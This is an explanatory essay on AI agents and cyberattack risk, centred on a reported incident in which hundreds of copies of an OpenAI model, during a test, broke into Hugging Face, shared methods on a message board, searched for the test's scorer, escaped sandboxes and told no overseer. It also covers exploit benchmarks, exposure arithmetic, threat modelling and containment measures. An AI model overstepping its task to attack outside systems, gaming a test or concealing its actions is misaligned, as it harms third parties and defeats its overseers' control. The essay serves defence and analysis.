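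Nearly all of the agents ran the same model, so they had much the same knowledge and inclinations, which may be why so few refused. When seven hundred copies of a model agree to break the law, that is closer to one decision repeated many times than to seven hundred people each deciding separately. Copies can still reach different conclusions when they meet the situation in different ways, as the agent that refused shows. But an attacker that can recruit hundreds of near-duplicates of itself has no close human parallel, even if each one reasons in a recognisable way.

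### Could anyone have predicted them?

Harari usually calls AI "alien" to mean that people can't foresee what it will come up with. Cotra's surprise is good evidence for this. She studies AI risk for a living and had seen OpenAI's first announcement, but was still wrong about the scale of the incident, the messaging and the motive. OpenAI's failure to foresee the attack is weaker evidence, because Patel says its incident responders didn't know about the agents' communication network when the tests resumed.

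People can predict the general kind of an event without predicting its details. Bruce Schneier's comparison with a genie describes a tendency that researchers have known about for years, and an impossible task makes it more likely to appear. Developers can also measure it. OpenAI did so afterwards and found that GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped its target in nearly half of its runs. Anyone who had known that figure in June could have expected tens of thousands of agents to cause trouble, though not that the trouble would include a message board or a hunt for an imaginary scorer.

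Patel says that in an interview with Greenblatt, he doubted that an AI would build an elaborate deception to pass a test, that copies with other tasks would join it, and that none of them would tell anyone. Greenblatt turned out to be right on all three points. This is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems, because he was in the middle of the investigation at the time and already knew what had happened.

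Semafor argues that commercial pressure may limit the problem, because nobody will want to use agents that decide on their own to hack into companies. That would give developers a reason to make agents more predictable, though they might not succeed. Semafor also acknowledges that models may become just reliable enough for companies to keep making them larger.

The attack gives less support to Harari's later fear that AI will do things people can't understand even afterwards. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed it in detail, down to which agent had proposed an idea and which had copied it. The amount of material gave them more trouble than any strangeness in it. They say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI, so they had to rely for much of it on a model that had been one of the attackers.

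## When does speed become a difference in kind?

According to SANS Internet Storm Center, AI is changing the speed, scale and cost of attacks, "not rewriting their physics". But most organisations depend on attacks being slow, rare and expensive. Installing a fix takes days or weeks, because somebody has to test it and find a time to restart the machine. Responders need hours to read an alert, work out what it means and decide what to shut down. Many weak systems survive only because nobody has tried to break into them. A large enough change in speed or cost could leave organisations too little time to respond and expose those weak systems, even if nobody invents a new technique.

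### A race between attack and repair

Suppose Larchfield's reporting program has a flaw. Attackers able to exploit it turn up at an average rate of *a* per day, and Larchfield fixes its flaws at an average rate of *f* per day. If both rates are constant and independent of each other, the chance that the flaw is still open and unexploited after *t* days is e^−(a+f)t. Multiplying this by *a* and adding it up over all the days to come gives the chance that an attacker gets in before the fix:

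a / (a + f)

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Average time between attacks | Average repair time | Chance that the attacker comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 30 days | 9% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 50% |
| 3 days | 30 days | 91% |
| 3 days | 1 day | 25% |

The technique is the same in every row. An "attack" here means an attempt that would succeed if the flaw were still open, so agents can raise *a* by trying more often or failing less often.

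Faster repair still helps, but to get back to 9% when attacks come every three days, Larchfield would have to fix flaws in about seven hours. A part-time programmer who comes in on Tuesdays can fix them within thirty days, but to do it in seven hours the company would need software that installs fixes without waiting for the programmer. So a large enough change in speed becomes a difference in kind for the defender, who has to organise the work differently even though the fix is the same.

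An increase in attacks matters most to organisations that used to be reasonably safe. A company that repairs flaws in a day and faces one attack every 300 days has a risk of about 0.3%, and a hundredfold increase in attacks raises it to 25%. Where the risk is already 91%, another tenfold increase, to more than three attacks a day, would only raise it to 99%.

Neither assumption holds exactly. Many companies install fixes on a fixed schedule, and if every repair took exactly 30 days, the first three figures would be about 10%, 63% and almost 100%. The rates also affect each other, because owners hurry to install fixes when they hear of attacks, and attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. The exploit_agent system that Google discovered was built to study fixes in this way. The formula therefore shows roughly how risk changes with speed, but it can't predict anyone's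 chance of a break-in.

The same arithmetic applies after a break-in, when the intruder tries to reach something valuable and the responders try to cut the intruder off. If responders need twelve hours on average (also an invented figure), an intruder who needs two weeks beats them about 3% of the time. One who needs 13 hours, roughly what OpenAI's agents took to go from their first machine at Hugging Face to administrator access, beats them 48% of the time. One who needs an hour beats them 92% of the time.

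### Systems that nobody has tried to break into

Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist for Daily Maverick, imagines a controller for the air conditioning and alarms in a hospital basement. Nobody has updated it since before the iPhone, it still has its default password, and it has been on the open internet for 15 years without trouble. Sidley calls it "merely unvisited" rather than secure, because he thinks there were never enough good hackers to try everything. ASIS International's *Cyberattack Preparation* similarly says that the supply of skilled people used to limit both the number and quality of attacks.

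In the formula, an obscure system is one with a very low *a*. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a capable attacker would attack the controller once every 300 years on average, and that nobody will ever fix it. The chance of a break-in over 15 years is then about 5%. With a hundred times as many attackers, it is over 99%. A system can therefore go from fairly safe to almost certainly compromised without any change to the system itself.

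Sidley's example is not ideal, because simple programs have been trying default passwords across the internet for years. In 2016 the Mirai botnet took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers that way. Obscurity better protects a system that an attacker has to study first, such as a program written for one company by someone who has since retired.

Some evidence suggests that AI weakens this protection too. Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, put an OpenAI model on a mock power plant network and told it almost nothing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model distinguished the industrial equipment from the ordinary computers, then found two zero-days in the software that manages the plant's protective relays, which few criminals know about. Rob T. Lee, Dragos's chief AI officer, warned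 that the minimum skill needed to scout a target is falling, according to Enter.co's *GPT-6 Cyber*. This was a laboratory exercise that Dragos ran with OpenAI, and it doesn't show that anyone is attacking power plants this way.

### Two worms

Attacks have been too fast for defenders before, even when the methods were familiar. Two of the best-known worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without a person's help, are examples.

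On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that guessed weak passwords, exploited the trust that machines placed in one another, and used flaws in two common network programs. Specialists already knew about weaknesses of these kinds. The worm still disabled thousands of machines, partly because it kept reinfecting them until they could do nothing else. The usual estimate of 6,000, about a tenth of the internet at the time, was little more than a guess. Programmers at Berkeley and elsewhere analyzed the worm and had fixes ready within about a day, but some sites couldn't receive them because they had disconnected from the network. Although the weaknesses were familiar, the attack showed that defenders needed a new kind of institution, and within weeks the US Defense Department's research agency had set up a permanent team at Carnegie Mellon University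 to coordinate responses to such emergencies.

The Slammer worm of 25 January 2003 was far faster. It used a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. David Moore, Vern Paxson and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. That was too little time for people to organise a response or install the patch. The worm infected at least 75,000 computers, cash machines stopped working and airlines cancelled flights.

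Yet the old remedy worked for anyone who had installed Microsoft's fix during those six months. Once the attack had begun, it was too late to react. Slammer also shows where the exposure formula fails. The rate of attack on this flaw was low for months, then rose within minutes above any possible rate of repair, so an average over the whole period would have hidden the danger.

Unlike both worms, an AI agent can change its method. Slammer was 376 bytes long and could do only one thing, so network operators contained it by blocking the one type of traffic it used. An agent that is blocked can read the error message and try something else. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) describes CAIRN, a free tool whose agents repeatedly assess their surroundings and decide what to do next. Google saw attackers using it against organisations including American aerospace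 companies.

The best measurement of this flexibility comes from the test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) found in *ExploitGym* that GPT-5.5 obtained the flag in 210 tasks, but in 90 of them it used a different flaw from the one it was given. Usually the agent found an easier flaw near the one it was studying. Occasionally it abandoned its assigned flaw as useless and searched for others.

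A defender facing such an attacker has to win several races at once. If Larchfield has ten independent flaws, each with the 9% risk in the first row of the table, the chance that the attacker gets in through at least one of them is 61%.

Agents are much slower than worms, though, and more expensive. Slammer spread for free, while someone has to pay for an agent's reasoning at every new target. That may not be the attacker. Rediff reports that criminals who hijack other people's AI accounts have run up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. An attacker could also combine the two, using an agent to find a flaw and a worm to spread through it.

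### How fast are attackers getting?

Google's threat researchers counted an average of 18 exploited flaws a month from January to August 2026, up from 10.5 a month in 2025, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). They think most of the growth came from flaws that were already public, possibly because AI makes it easier to turn a published fix into an attack.

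Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's software for controlling computers remotely. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven. A company that installs fixes once a month would probably have been too late. This is a single case, and Google chose it as a striking one. Sidley says that what took a hacker two years in 2018 now takes a few hours, but he gives no source.

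Any average time from disclosure to attack also leaves out the flaws that nobody attacks, which are nearly all of them. Software makers and researchers disclosed 10,740 flaws in August, twice as many as in January. Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. Flaws that AI had probably found were more dangerous on average, since half of them let an attacker run commands on the target remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Even so, Google considers the confirmed attacks on AI-discovered flaws an early indicator, not an established trend (Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026)).

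Google's total counts each flaw once, whether an attacker uses it against a single ministry or fifty thousand shops. The total is therefore a poor measure of *a*, the rate at which any particular organisation is attacked, and nobody seems to publish a good one.

### How capable are the agents?

Laboratory tests show a clearer trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert, and estimates the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase in a year. The next two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above even that trend.

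AISI can no longer measure how long a task Mythos Preview can complete, because its own test tasks are too short. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. Few experts have attempted the longest tasks, so the estimates of their length are the least certain.

AISI's cyber ranges test whether a model can combine such skills into a whole attack. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The models started inside both networks, which were small and, like the *Zero Energy* network, undefended.

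ExploitGym scores depend heavily on who ran the test. Wang and colleagues gave each agent two hours per task and turned off several standard protections. Their best models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved 157 and 120 of the 898 tasks. According to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster*, OpenAI's own score for GPT-5.5 was nearly twice theirs. Only results from the same tester are therefore roughly comparable. The later OpenAI scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and from Help Net Security's article on GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work.

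| Model | Tested by | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Wang and colleagues | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Wang and colleagues | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 30.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | 48.5% |

A score of 48.5% may be closer to the maximum than it looks, because some of the tasks may be impossible. Wang and colleagues did not have a working exploit for every flaw, so they could not say how many tasks were impossible.

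Models might do well on old flaws because their training data described them. OpenAI therefore also tested Astra on flaws from the previous three months, where it scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* avoids the problem by testing models on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra completed 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 34. Neither completed any in the hardest group.

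The cost of an attack matters as much as the success rate, because it determines which targets are worth attacking. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task. Counting failed attempts, each of its 120 working exploits cost about $260, compared with about $420 for the older GPT-5.4. In a separate test of flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, Mythos Preview cost about $300 per run, based on totals in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. David Brumley, who worked on that test, said Google might pay up to $10,000 for the kind of exploit Mythos Preview was producing. He also cautioned that success against Chrome may not carry over to other targets, such as web applications (Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026)).

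### Which parts of an attack are still expensive?

An exploit is only one part of an attack, so making exploits easier to produce doesn't necessarily make the whole attack easier. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2025, divides an attack into stages and looks for those that have always required the most time, skill or money. The researchers studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, identified seven typical attack chains, and wrote 50 test problems aimed at the most demanding stages. They reasoned that AI changes the threat most when it makes one of those stages easy, and hardly at all when it speeds up something that was already easy.

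Suppose, for example, that an attack takes a criminal 100 hours: 10 to scout the target, 60 to build an exploit, 10 to move through the network and 20 to turn the stolen data into money. If AI makes the scouting ten times faster, the attack still takes 91 hours. If AI makes building the exploit ten times faster instead, the attack takes 46. Even if the first three stages took no time at all, the criminal would still need 20 hours to turn the data into money, so the attack would be only five times faster. The hundredfold increase in the exposure table would require AI to remove nearly every bottleneck, or many more people to become attackers.

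A flaw called php2shell tested this in the autumn of 2026. It affects PHP, the language used by roughly 69% of websites whose programming language can be identified. A researcher found the flaw with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and after its disclosure, leaders including Japan's prime minister urged people to install the fix. Many specialists expected mass break-ins. Hacktron's *php2shell* reports that attackers scanned widely and made many attempts, but that by late October there was no convincing public evidence that they had succeeded at scale.

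Hacktron, which makes an AI agent that looks for security flaws, thinks one reason is that every server needs its own version of the attack. It gave five AI models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to a different setup. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours for $100, and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six hours for $131. Three open models, which anyone can download, each failed after more than 18 hours. At $100 a site, adapting the exploit to a thousand different sites would cost $100,000, whereas the Slammer worm infected 75,000 machines for free. Many sites share the same setup, though, and the later ones would presumably be cheaper.

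The author also tried Mythos on a public challenge, a deliberately vulnerable server with a Bitcoin key on it. The model got a version of the attack working on a local copy in under two hours. But so many other people were attacking the real server that it kept crashing, and the model could not finish the attack for hours.

If the strongest models can do this and open models can't, criminals will find it harder to carry out these attacks, because companies restrict and monitor access to the strongest models. Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's safety filters back on for GPT-5.5 and found that they blocked 88.2% of attempts before the agent used any tools. The remaining attempts got no further than reconnaissance.

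This could also explain why the average number of zero-days that attackers exploited rose only from eight to 11 a month in Google's figures, despite the jump in August. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that either AI is not yet good enough at finding important zero-days or attackers are using them unnoticed, and he considered the second less likely. Irregular's results make his first explanation hard to accept for the best models, but it may still be true of the models that most attackers can get.

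If so, the protection is temporary. AISI estimates that open models are now 4 to 7 months behind the leading ones on hacking tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. Hacktron's controlled test used only one target and apparently one run per model, so it can't show how long the gap will last for the hardest attacks.

Two other bottlenecks may last longer. Hacktron points out that stolen company data is hard to sell and that hackers can go to prison, and better models don't change either fact. Staying hidden also remains difficult. On Irregular's tests of evading detection, Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra was better at nearly everything else. An agent that breaks in within minutes but sets off alarms gives responders a chance to stop it, provided someone is on duty.

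Several of the bottlenecks that protect organisations from criminals did not protect Hugging Face from OpenAI's agents. An agent that nobody told to attack has less need to make money from the attack, and these agents were not trying to sell data. The threat of prison did not deter them, and access to the strongest models was not a constraint because the agents already ran on them.

### Can repair speed up too?

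Defenders can use the same models, and often get access to the best ones first. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious flaws in Firefox that earlier AI testing had missed, and Mozilla has fixed many of them, some with patches the model helped write. AI can also shorten an investigation from days to hours, as it did at Hugging Face. This raises *f* in the exposure formula. Finding a flaw before any attacker does is better still, because attackers may never get the chance to exploit it.

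In the most ambitious attempt so far, OpenAI's agents spent about 30 hours examining the core of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. They found 948 flaws that would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. To use any of them, an attacker would already need to be able to run programs on that machine. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) puts the cost at about $1.21 million, or nearly $1,300 per flaw.

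Ten days after the agents had finished and people had checked the results, Linux's developers had fixed 61 of the flaws and had patches waiting for 43 more. That is quick for volunteers and company programmers who have other work to do, but about nine in ten flaws were still open, and finding them had become far faster than repairing them. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that OpenAI concluded automatic patching is now "essential". OpenAI sells the models, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, was cautiously hopeful in November. He wrote that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true".

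Hospitals, schools and companies like Larchfield also have to install a fix once it is written, and old software, staff shortages or the cost of switching a system off can delay this for months or years. So far, AI has helped more with writing fixes than with installing them. Until installation catches up, faster discovery can make things worse for slow organisations, because attackers can learn from every published fix about a flaw that those organisations still have. Hacktron's defensive AI agent, for example, discovered the BeyondTrust flaw that attackers were exploiting within four days.

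## What does each description change in a threat model?

A threat model is supposed to guide an organisation in deciding what to repair first when it can't repair everything in time. An analyst can build one from the attackers, their techniques or the assets worth protecting. The conventional-attack view fits models built from techniques or assets. Agents that attack without hostile intent are a problem mainly for models built from attackers.

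### Attackers, techniques and assets

An attacker-centred model begins with the people who might do harm. For each of them, the analyst asks whether they want to attack (intent), whether they are able to (capability) and whether anything gives them a way in (opportunity). Larchfield's owner took this approach when she listed a dishonest employee and criminals who want bank details.

In a technique-centred model, the analyst goes through a catalogue of attack methods such as MITRE ATT&CK, identifies those that would work against the organisation's systems, and checks that something would block or detect each one. In an asset-centred model, the analyst starts with the assets whose loss would harm the organisation most and traces the routes by which anyone could reach them. An analyst at Hugging Face could have identified the store of 136 keys this way without considering AI agents.

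Neither model depends on guessing who will attack, because a leaked key works for anyone who holds it. But both can overlook how agents combine flaws, credentials and permissions into routes that, as OpenAI writes in its technical report on the July intrusion, "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". Human attackers do this too, and defenders have long drawn diagrams of possible attack chains, so the remedy is to draw more of them and keep them up to date.

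A deeper problem with the attacker-centred model is that it can overlook agents that have no hostile intent. Some organisations score intent, capability and opportunity from 0 to 5 and multiply the scores. An agent looking up a health statistic gets 0 for intent, so its total is 0, however capable it is and however many services are open.

An analyst could replace intent with a measure of how often agents get stuck. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. Those tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with more room to reason also used the board more, but hard tasks keep agents running longer, so the effects of difficulty and room to reason are hard to separate.

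Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 agents visit a website each year to look something up. If 2% of them can't find it, and 1% of those then break in by exploiting a weakness, the site suffers two intrusions a year even though no one meant it harm. The owner has little control over the 1%, which depends mostly on the companies that build and run the agents. But the owner can reduce the 2% by making public information easier to find, a defence that someone working from a list of likely attackers would rarely think of.

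### When nobody ordered the attack

Aybars Tuncdogan, an associate professor at King's College London's business school, told The Irish Times that more valuable assets normally attract more sophisticated targeted attacks. Defenders rely on this pattern when they assume that no skilled attacker will bother with them. He argued that the breach of Australia's Medicare portal did not fit the pattern, because an AI system attacked a government to get one simple figure. He said the system prioritises completing its assigned task over everything else.

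Worms and password-guessing programs have always hit worthless machines, but those attacks are crude and untargeted, so they don't contradict him. The Medicare case is weaker support than it looks, since the published accounts don't establish how much skill the breach took. Hugging Face is the better example because agents there used several zero-days to learn how a test might be scored.

Cost could partly restore the link between the effort put into an attack and the value of its target. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, warned that the rising cost of running the best models may favour well-resourced attackers who select high-value targets. That reasoning fits an attacker who pays for an attack and wants a return. It applies less to an agent that breaks in while doing a task for a client, who is paying for an answer and may not know that part of the money is funding a break-in. Even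 so, an agent with a small budget can't spend thirty hours trying to get a rainfall table.

Deterrence weakens when nobody ordered the attack. A court can't imprison a model, though governments and customers can still pressure the company that runs the agents with lawsuits, fines or cancelled contracts. This may make the company more careful, but it can't change the decision to attack, because nobody at the company made it.

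Profiling by motive can mislead investigators. They often work backwards from what an intruder took to who would want it. If an agent enters a health ministry's systems during a diplomatic quarrel, they may suspect the other government when the agent was actually working on someone's homework.

Technical evidence remains a more reliable basis for attribution than motive. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's investigation found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the storage account that the agents used. Together with the matching stolen credentials, these clues connected the two companies' investigations without a theory of motive. A victim still has good reason to identify the source, because the company running the agents can stop them and search its records for other victims.

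The points above apply to errands and tests. An attacker-centred model describes the espionage group that used agents against more than 200 organisations well, because the group had a motive, chose its targets and could fear exposure. A threat model for 2026 needs an entry for each kind of case.

### A key to the rainfall archive

The Wexmoor Rainfall Office, an invented public agency, has six employees and publishes measurements from 140 weather stations. It has left a service key, much like the one Larchfield leaked, in the code of its public map. The key never expires, and anyone who has it can read and change the files in the office's archive. The archive holds no personal data, and almost everything in it appears on the website within a month.

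An analyst who takes the conventional-attack view knows that the office should cancel the key, but she puts the payroll system's update first because that system holds the staff's bank details. She expects either a program that collects leaked keys or a criminal trying to get from the archive into the ministry's network, so she sets the alarms to react to bulk downloads and known attack tools.

An analyst who accepts the alien-intellect view, or only its claim about who directs the attack, considers a different kind of intruder. For example, someone asks an agent how much rain fell in a certain village last week. The figure isn't public yet, so the agent finds the access key, reads one file and leaves.

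| | Conventional-attack view | Alien-intellect view |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | After the payroll update | The same day |
| Expected attacker | A key-collecting program, or a criminal who wants to reach the ministry | Any company's agent that needs an unpublished figure |
| Alarm threshold | Bulk downloads or known attack tools | A single use of the key by an unfamiliar machine |
| Response | Cancel the key, check for lateral movement, restore altered files | The same, and find the agent's operator, who can stop it and preserve its records |

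The low threshold is practical only because the key has one legitimate user. If the office tried to flag odd behaviour among 50,000 daily visits, a rule that wrongly flagged one visit in a thousand would produce 50 false alarms a day, far more than six people could investigate. But a high threshold can miss real intrusions. Check Point's *Three AI security disclosures, fourteen days* reports that Anthropic's models entered three organisations through weak passwords and services that required no login, and that two of the three didn't know about the intrusions until Anthropic called them. Check Point sells security products, but that detail doesn't depend on its sales pitch.

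Both analysts have also been thinking about theft, but an archive with nothing worth stealing may still need protection from tampering. Flood engineers use its rainfall records, and anyone with the key can change them. An agent might edit the files just to leave a message for other agents, as OpenAI's did on DseWiki.

Cancelling the key takes a few minutes, so a sensible office would do it at once under either view. The analysts would differ more over expensive repairs. If the office needed new archive software for $80,000, the first analyst could reasonably decide that the rainfall figures aren't worth the price. The second would worry more, but might find it cheaper to publish the figures daily and take the archive off the internet.

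### Should organisations treat agents as insiders?

The rainfall office has to deal with other people's agents, but many organisations also run their own. TechRadar's *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* proposes treating these as insider risk, the danger that an organisation's own staff misuse their access or handle it carelessly. The chief marketing officer of Mimecast, a security vendor, wrote the article, which cites Mimecast's own data on employees' use of unapproved AI tools. Such a company benefits from the argument that existing insider-risk programmes need extending, but the article's first recommendation, a live inventory of every AI tool in use, is sound.

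The author argues that an agent works with an employee's access rights, within whatever limits the employee has set. Organisations already review who has access to what, cancel the accounts of people who leave, and look for departures from a user's normal behaviour. The author thinks these practices carry over to agents but concedes that many of the tools do not. Software that looks for data leaks is designed for files moving at a human pace, and access controls can't detect an agent that gradually does more than anyone intended while staying within its permissions.

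Much of this is right, particularly for the careless insider. But the article goes too far when it claims that the same agent becomes a different risk in different hands because only the human has changed. OpenAI's experiments partly support the claim. In preliminary tests, the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial coding product cut the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to less than one per cent of the baseline. However, Anthropic's three models behaved differently from one another after reaching real systems through the same kind of misconfigured test, so the choice of model also matters.

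Several parts of an insider-risk programme don't carry over to AI agents. Managers may watch for resentment, debts or an approaching resignation, none of which an agent has. Disciplinary action won't deter it. A new agent has no record of normal behaviour to compare with, and one that switches from bookkeeping to debugging may change its behaviour completely within a minute. Employers also assume that dishonest employees are rare and mostly act alone, but hundreds of copies of one model may make the same bad decision at about the same time.

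The insider comparison also depends on who is defending. In July the agents were insiders at OpenAI, which had given them credentials, but to Hugging Face they were outsiders with stolen keys. Cunningham (2026) argues in *AI Agents* that someone has to keep watching an agent after approving it, which holds in either case. *AI Agents* was written for the security company Darktrace, another seller of monitoring tools.

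### Containing an agent

Engineers who store chlorine ask where it could leak, how far it would spread and how quickly somebody could close a valve. A company that runs powerful agents can ask the same kinds of questions, which don't depend on motive, alongside the usual ones about criminals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists two ways the company's model could cause severe harm through hacking: malicious people could use it, or it could take unauthorised actions by itself. Safeguards against unauthorised actions have to work during internal development too, before the model has any customers.

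OpenAI's technical report on the July intrusion draws on both views. It calls the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape" and advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. But it also says that such agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". According to the report, minimal permissions, separated networks and strong authentication remain essential, but defenders should never rely on any single one of them.

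OpenAI therefore wants several controls that don't depend on one another. Suppose three controls each stop 90% of attempts. If they are independent, one attempt in a thousand gets past all three, but if they all rely on the same server, one flaw in it may defeat all three. Artifactory was such a shared weak point for OpenAI's sandboxes in July.

Even if an agent's chance of escaping were only one in a thousand, the probability that at least one of 1,200 agents escaped would be 70%, assuming each tried once and their chances were independent. Copies of a model tend to fail in the same way, which lowers that probability, but a copy that escapes can share its method with the others. So a developer also needs to detect escapes and stop them quickly.

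Since July, OpenAI has removed Artifactory from the environment where agents ran. It now bars high-risk runs from reaching the internet, even indirectly, and puts them in virtual machines behind two separate network barriers. It is adding tripwires and building tools that regularly attack its defences using its own models, because a later change can reopen a closed gap.

OpenAI also shifted the burden of proof after an alarm. Its staff had let the test continue after the June alert. Under the rules in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

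Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July records through the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape. A live case in September is better evidence than the replay. Within 15 minutes, the system flagged a model that had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

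That model had still got out, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop any model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A failure of the stop system also blocks OpenAI's most advanced research models.

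### What governments advise

On 1 May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (CISA, 2026). It is the first joint guidance that these countries, known as the Five Eyes, have issued specifically on AI agents. It is 30 pages long and contains over 100 pieces of advice, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

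The most important advice for a threat model, quoted in Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*, is that until security practices and tests mature, organisations should assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. An organisation can follow this advice without taking a view on whether agents have alien minds. In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring advises clients to keep records of how they reduced the risks, because it expects compliance demands to grow.

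In a statement on 4 August about the summer's incidents, Britain's NCSC referred to "human-like deceptive behaviour" by AI models, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*. Its recommendations were more conventional. Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, said that established security fundamentals remain essential, but that "Relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough" (UKTN's *NCSC concerned over unsanctioned actions of frontier AI models* (2026)).

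The NCSC's fuller guidance later that month applies the fundamentals to an agent that may try to escape. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency advises organisations not to rely only on a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends running higher-risk agents in strong sandboxes, blocking unapproved network connections, and keeping the agent separate from its supporting services. The NCSC also warns that an agent might find a flaw in these controls.

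DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, describes two four-level scales in the guidance. The network access scale runs from an unrestricted connection to no outside connection, with the model running locally. The computing scale runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one on dedicated hardware. The scales are useful for planning, but a system can be less strict than it looks. OpenAI's agents had no direct connection but got out through a supporting service. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the NCSC also wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" quickly.

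### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Guidance leaves organisations free to choose their own words for a threat, but the wording of a company's safety rules can determine whether work on a model stops. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for hacking ability, and the difference between them resembles the dispute over whether attacks by AI agents are new. A High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical capability brings a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector" with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

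A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. OpenAI gives two examples, which are automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, and automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- with suitable tools and no human intervention, it can find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working exploits for them
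- it can devise and carry out novel strategies for entire attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal

This test covers novel strategies as well as zero-days, though people sometimes shorten it to zero-days alone. Both conditions require hardened targets, so an agent that used leaked keys to log in to ten thousand careless organisations would meet neither, however much damage it did. That damage could be large. The NotPetya attack of 2017 caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, and it spread inside networks mainly through stolen passwords and a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed.

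Such an agent would probably count as High, so OpenAI could not ignore it. A High rating requires security controls during development and strong safeguards before release. A Critical rating requires safeguards against the harm itself during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified what those safeguards must achieve. This difference matters because the July intrusion happened during internal testing.

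| Case | Hardened targets? | Zero-days or a novel strategy? | Level under the 2025 wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with leaked keys to 10,000 careless organisations (invented) | No | No | Probably High |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Disputable | Yes | Arguably Critical |
| Astra in OpenAI's expert tests | Yes | Yes, zero-days | Critical |

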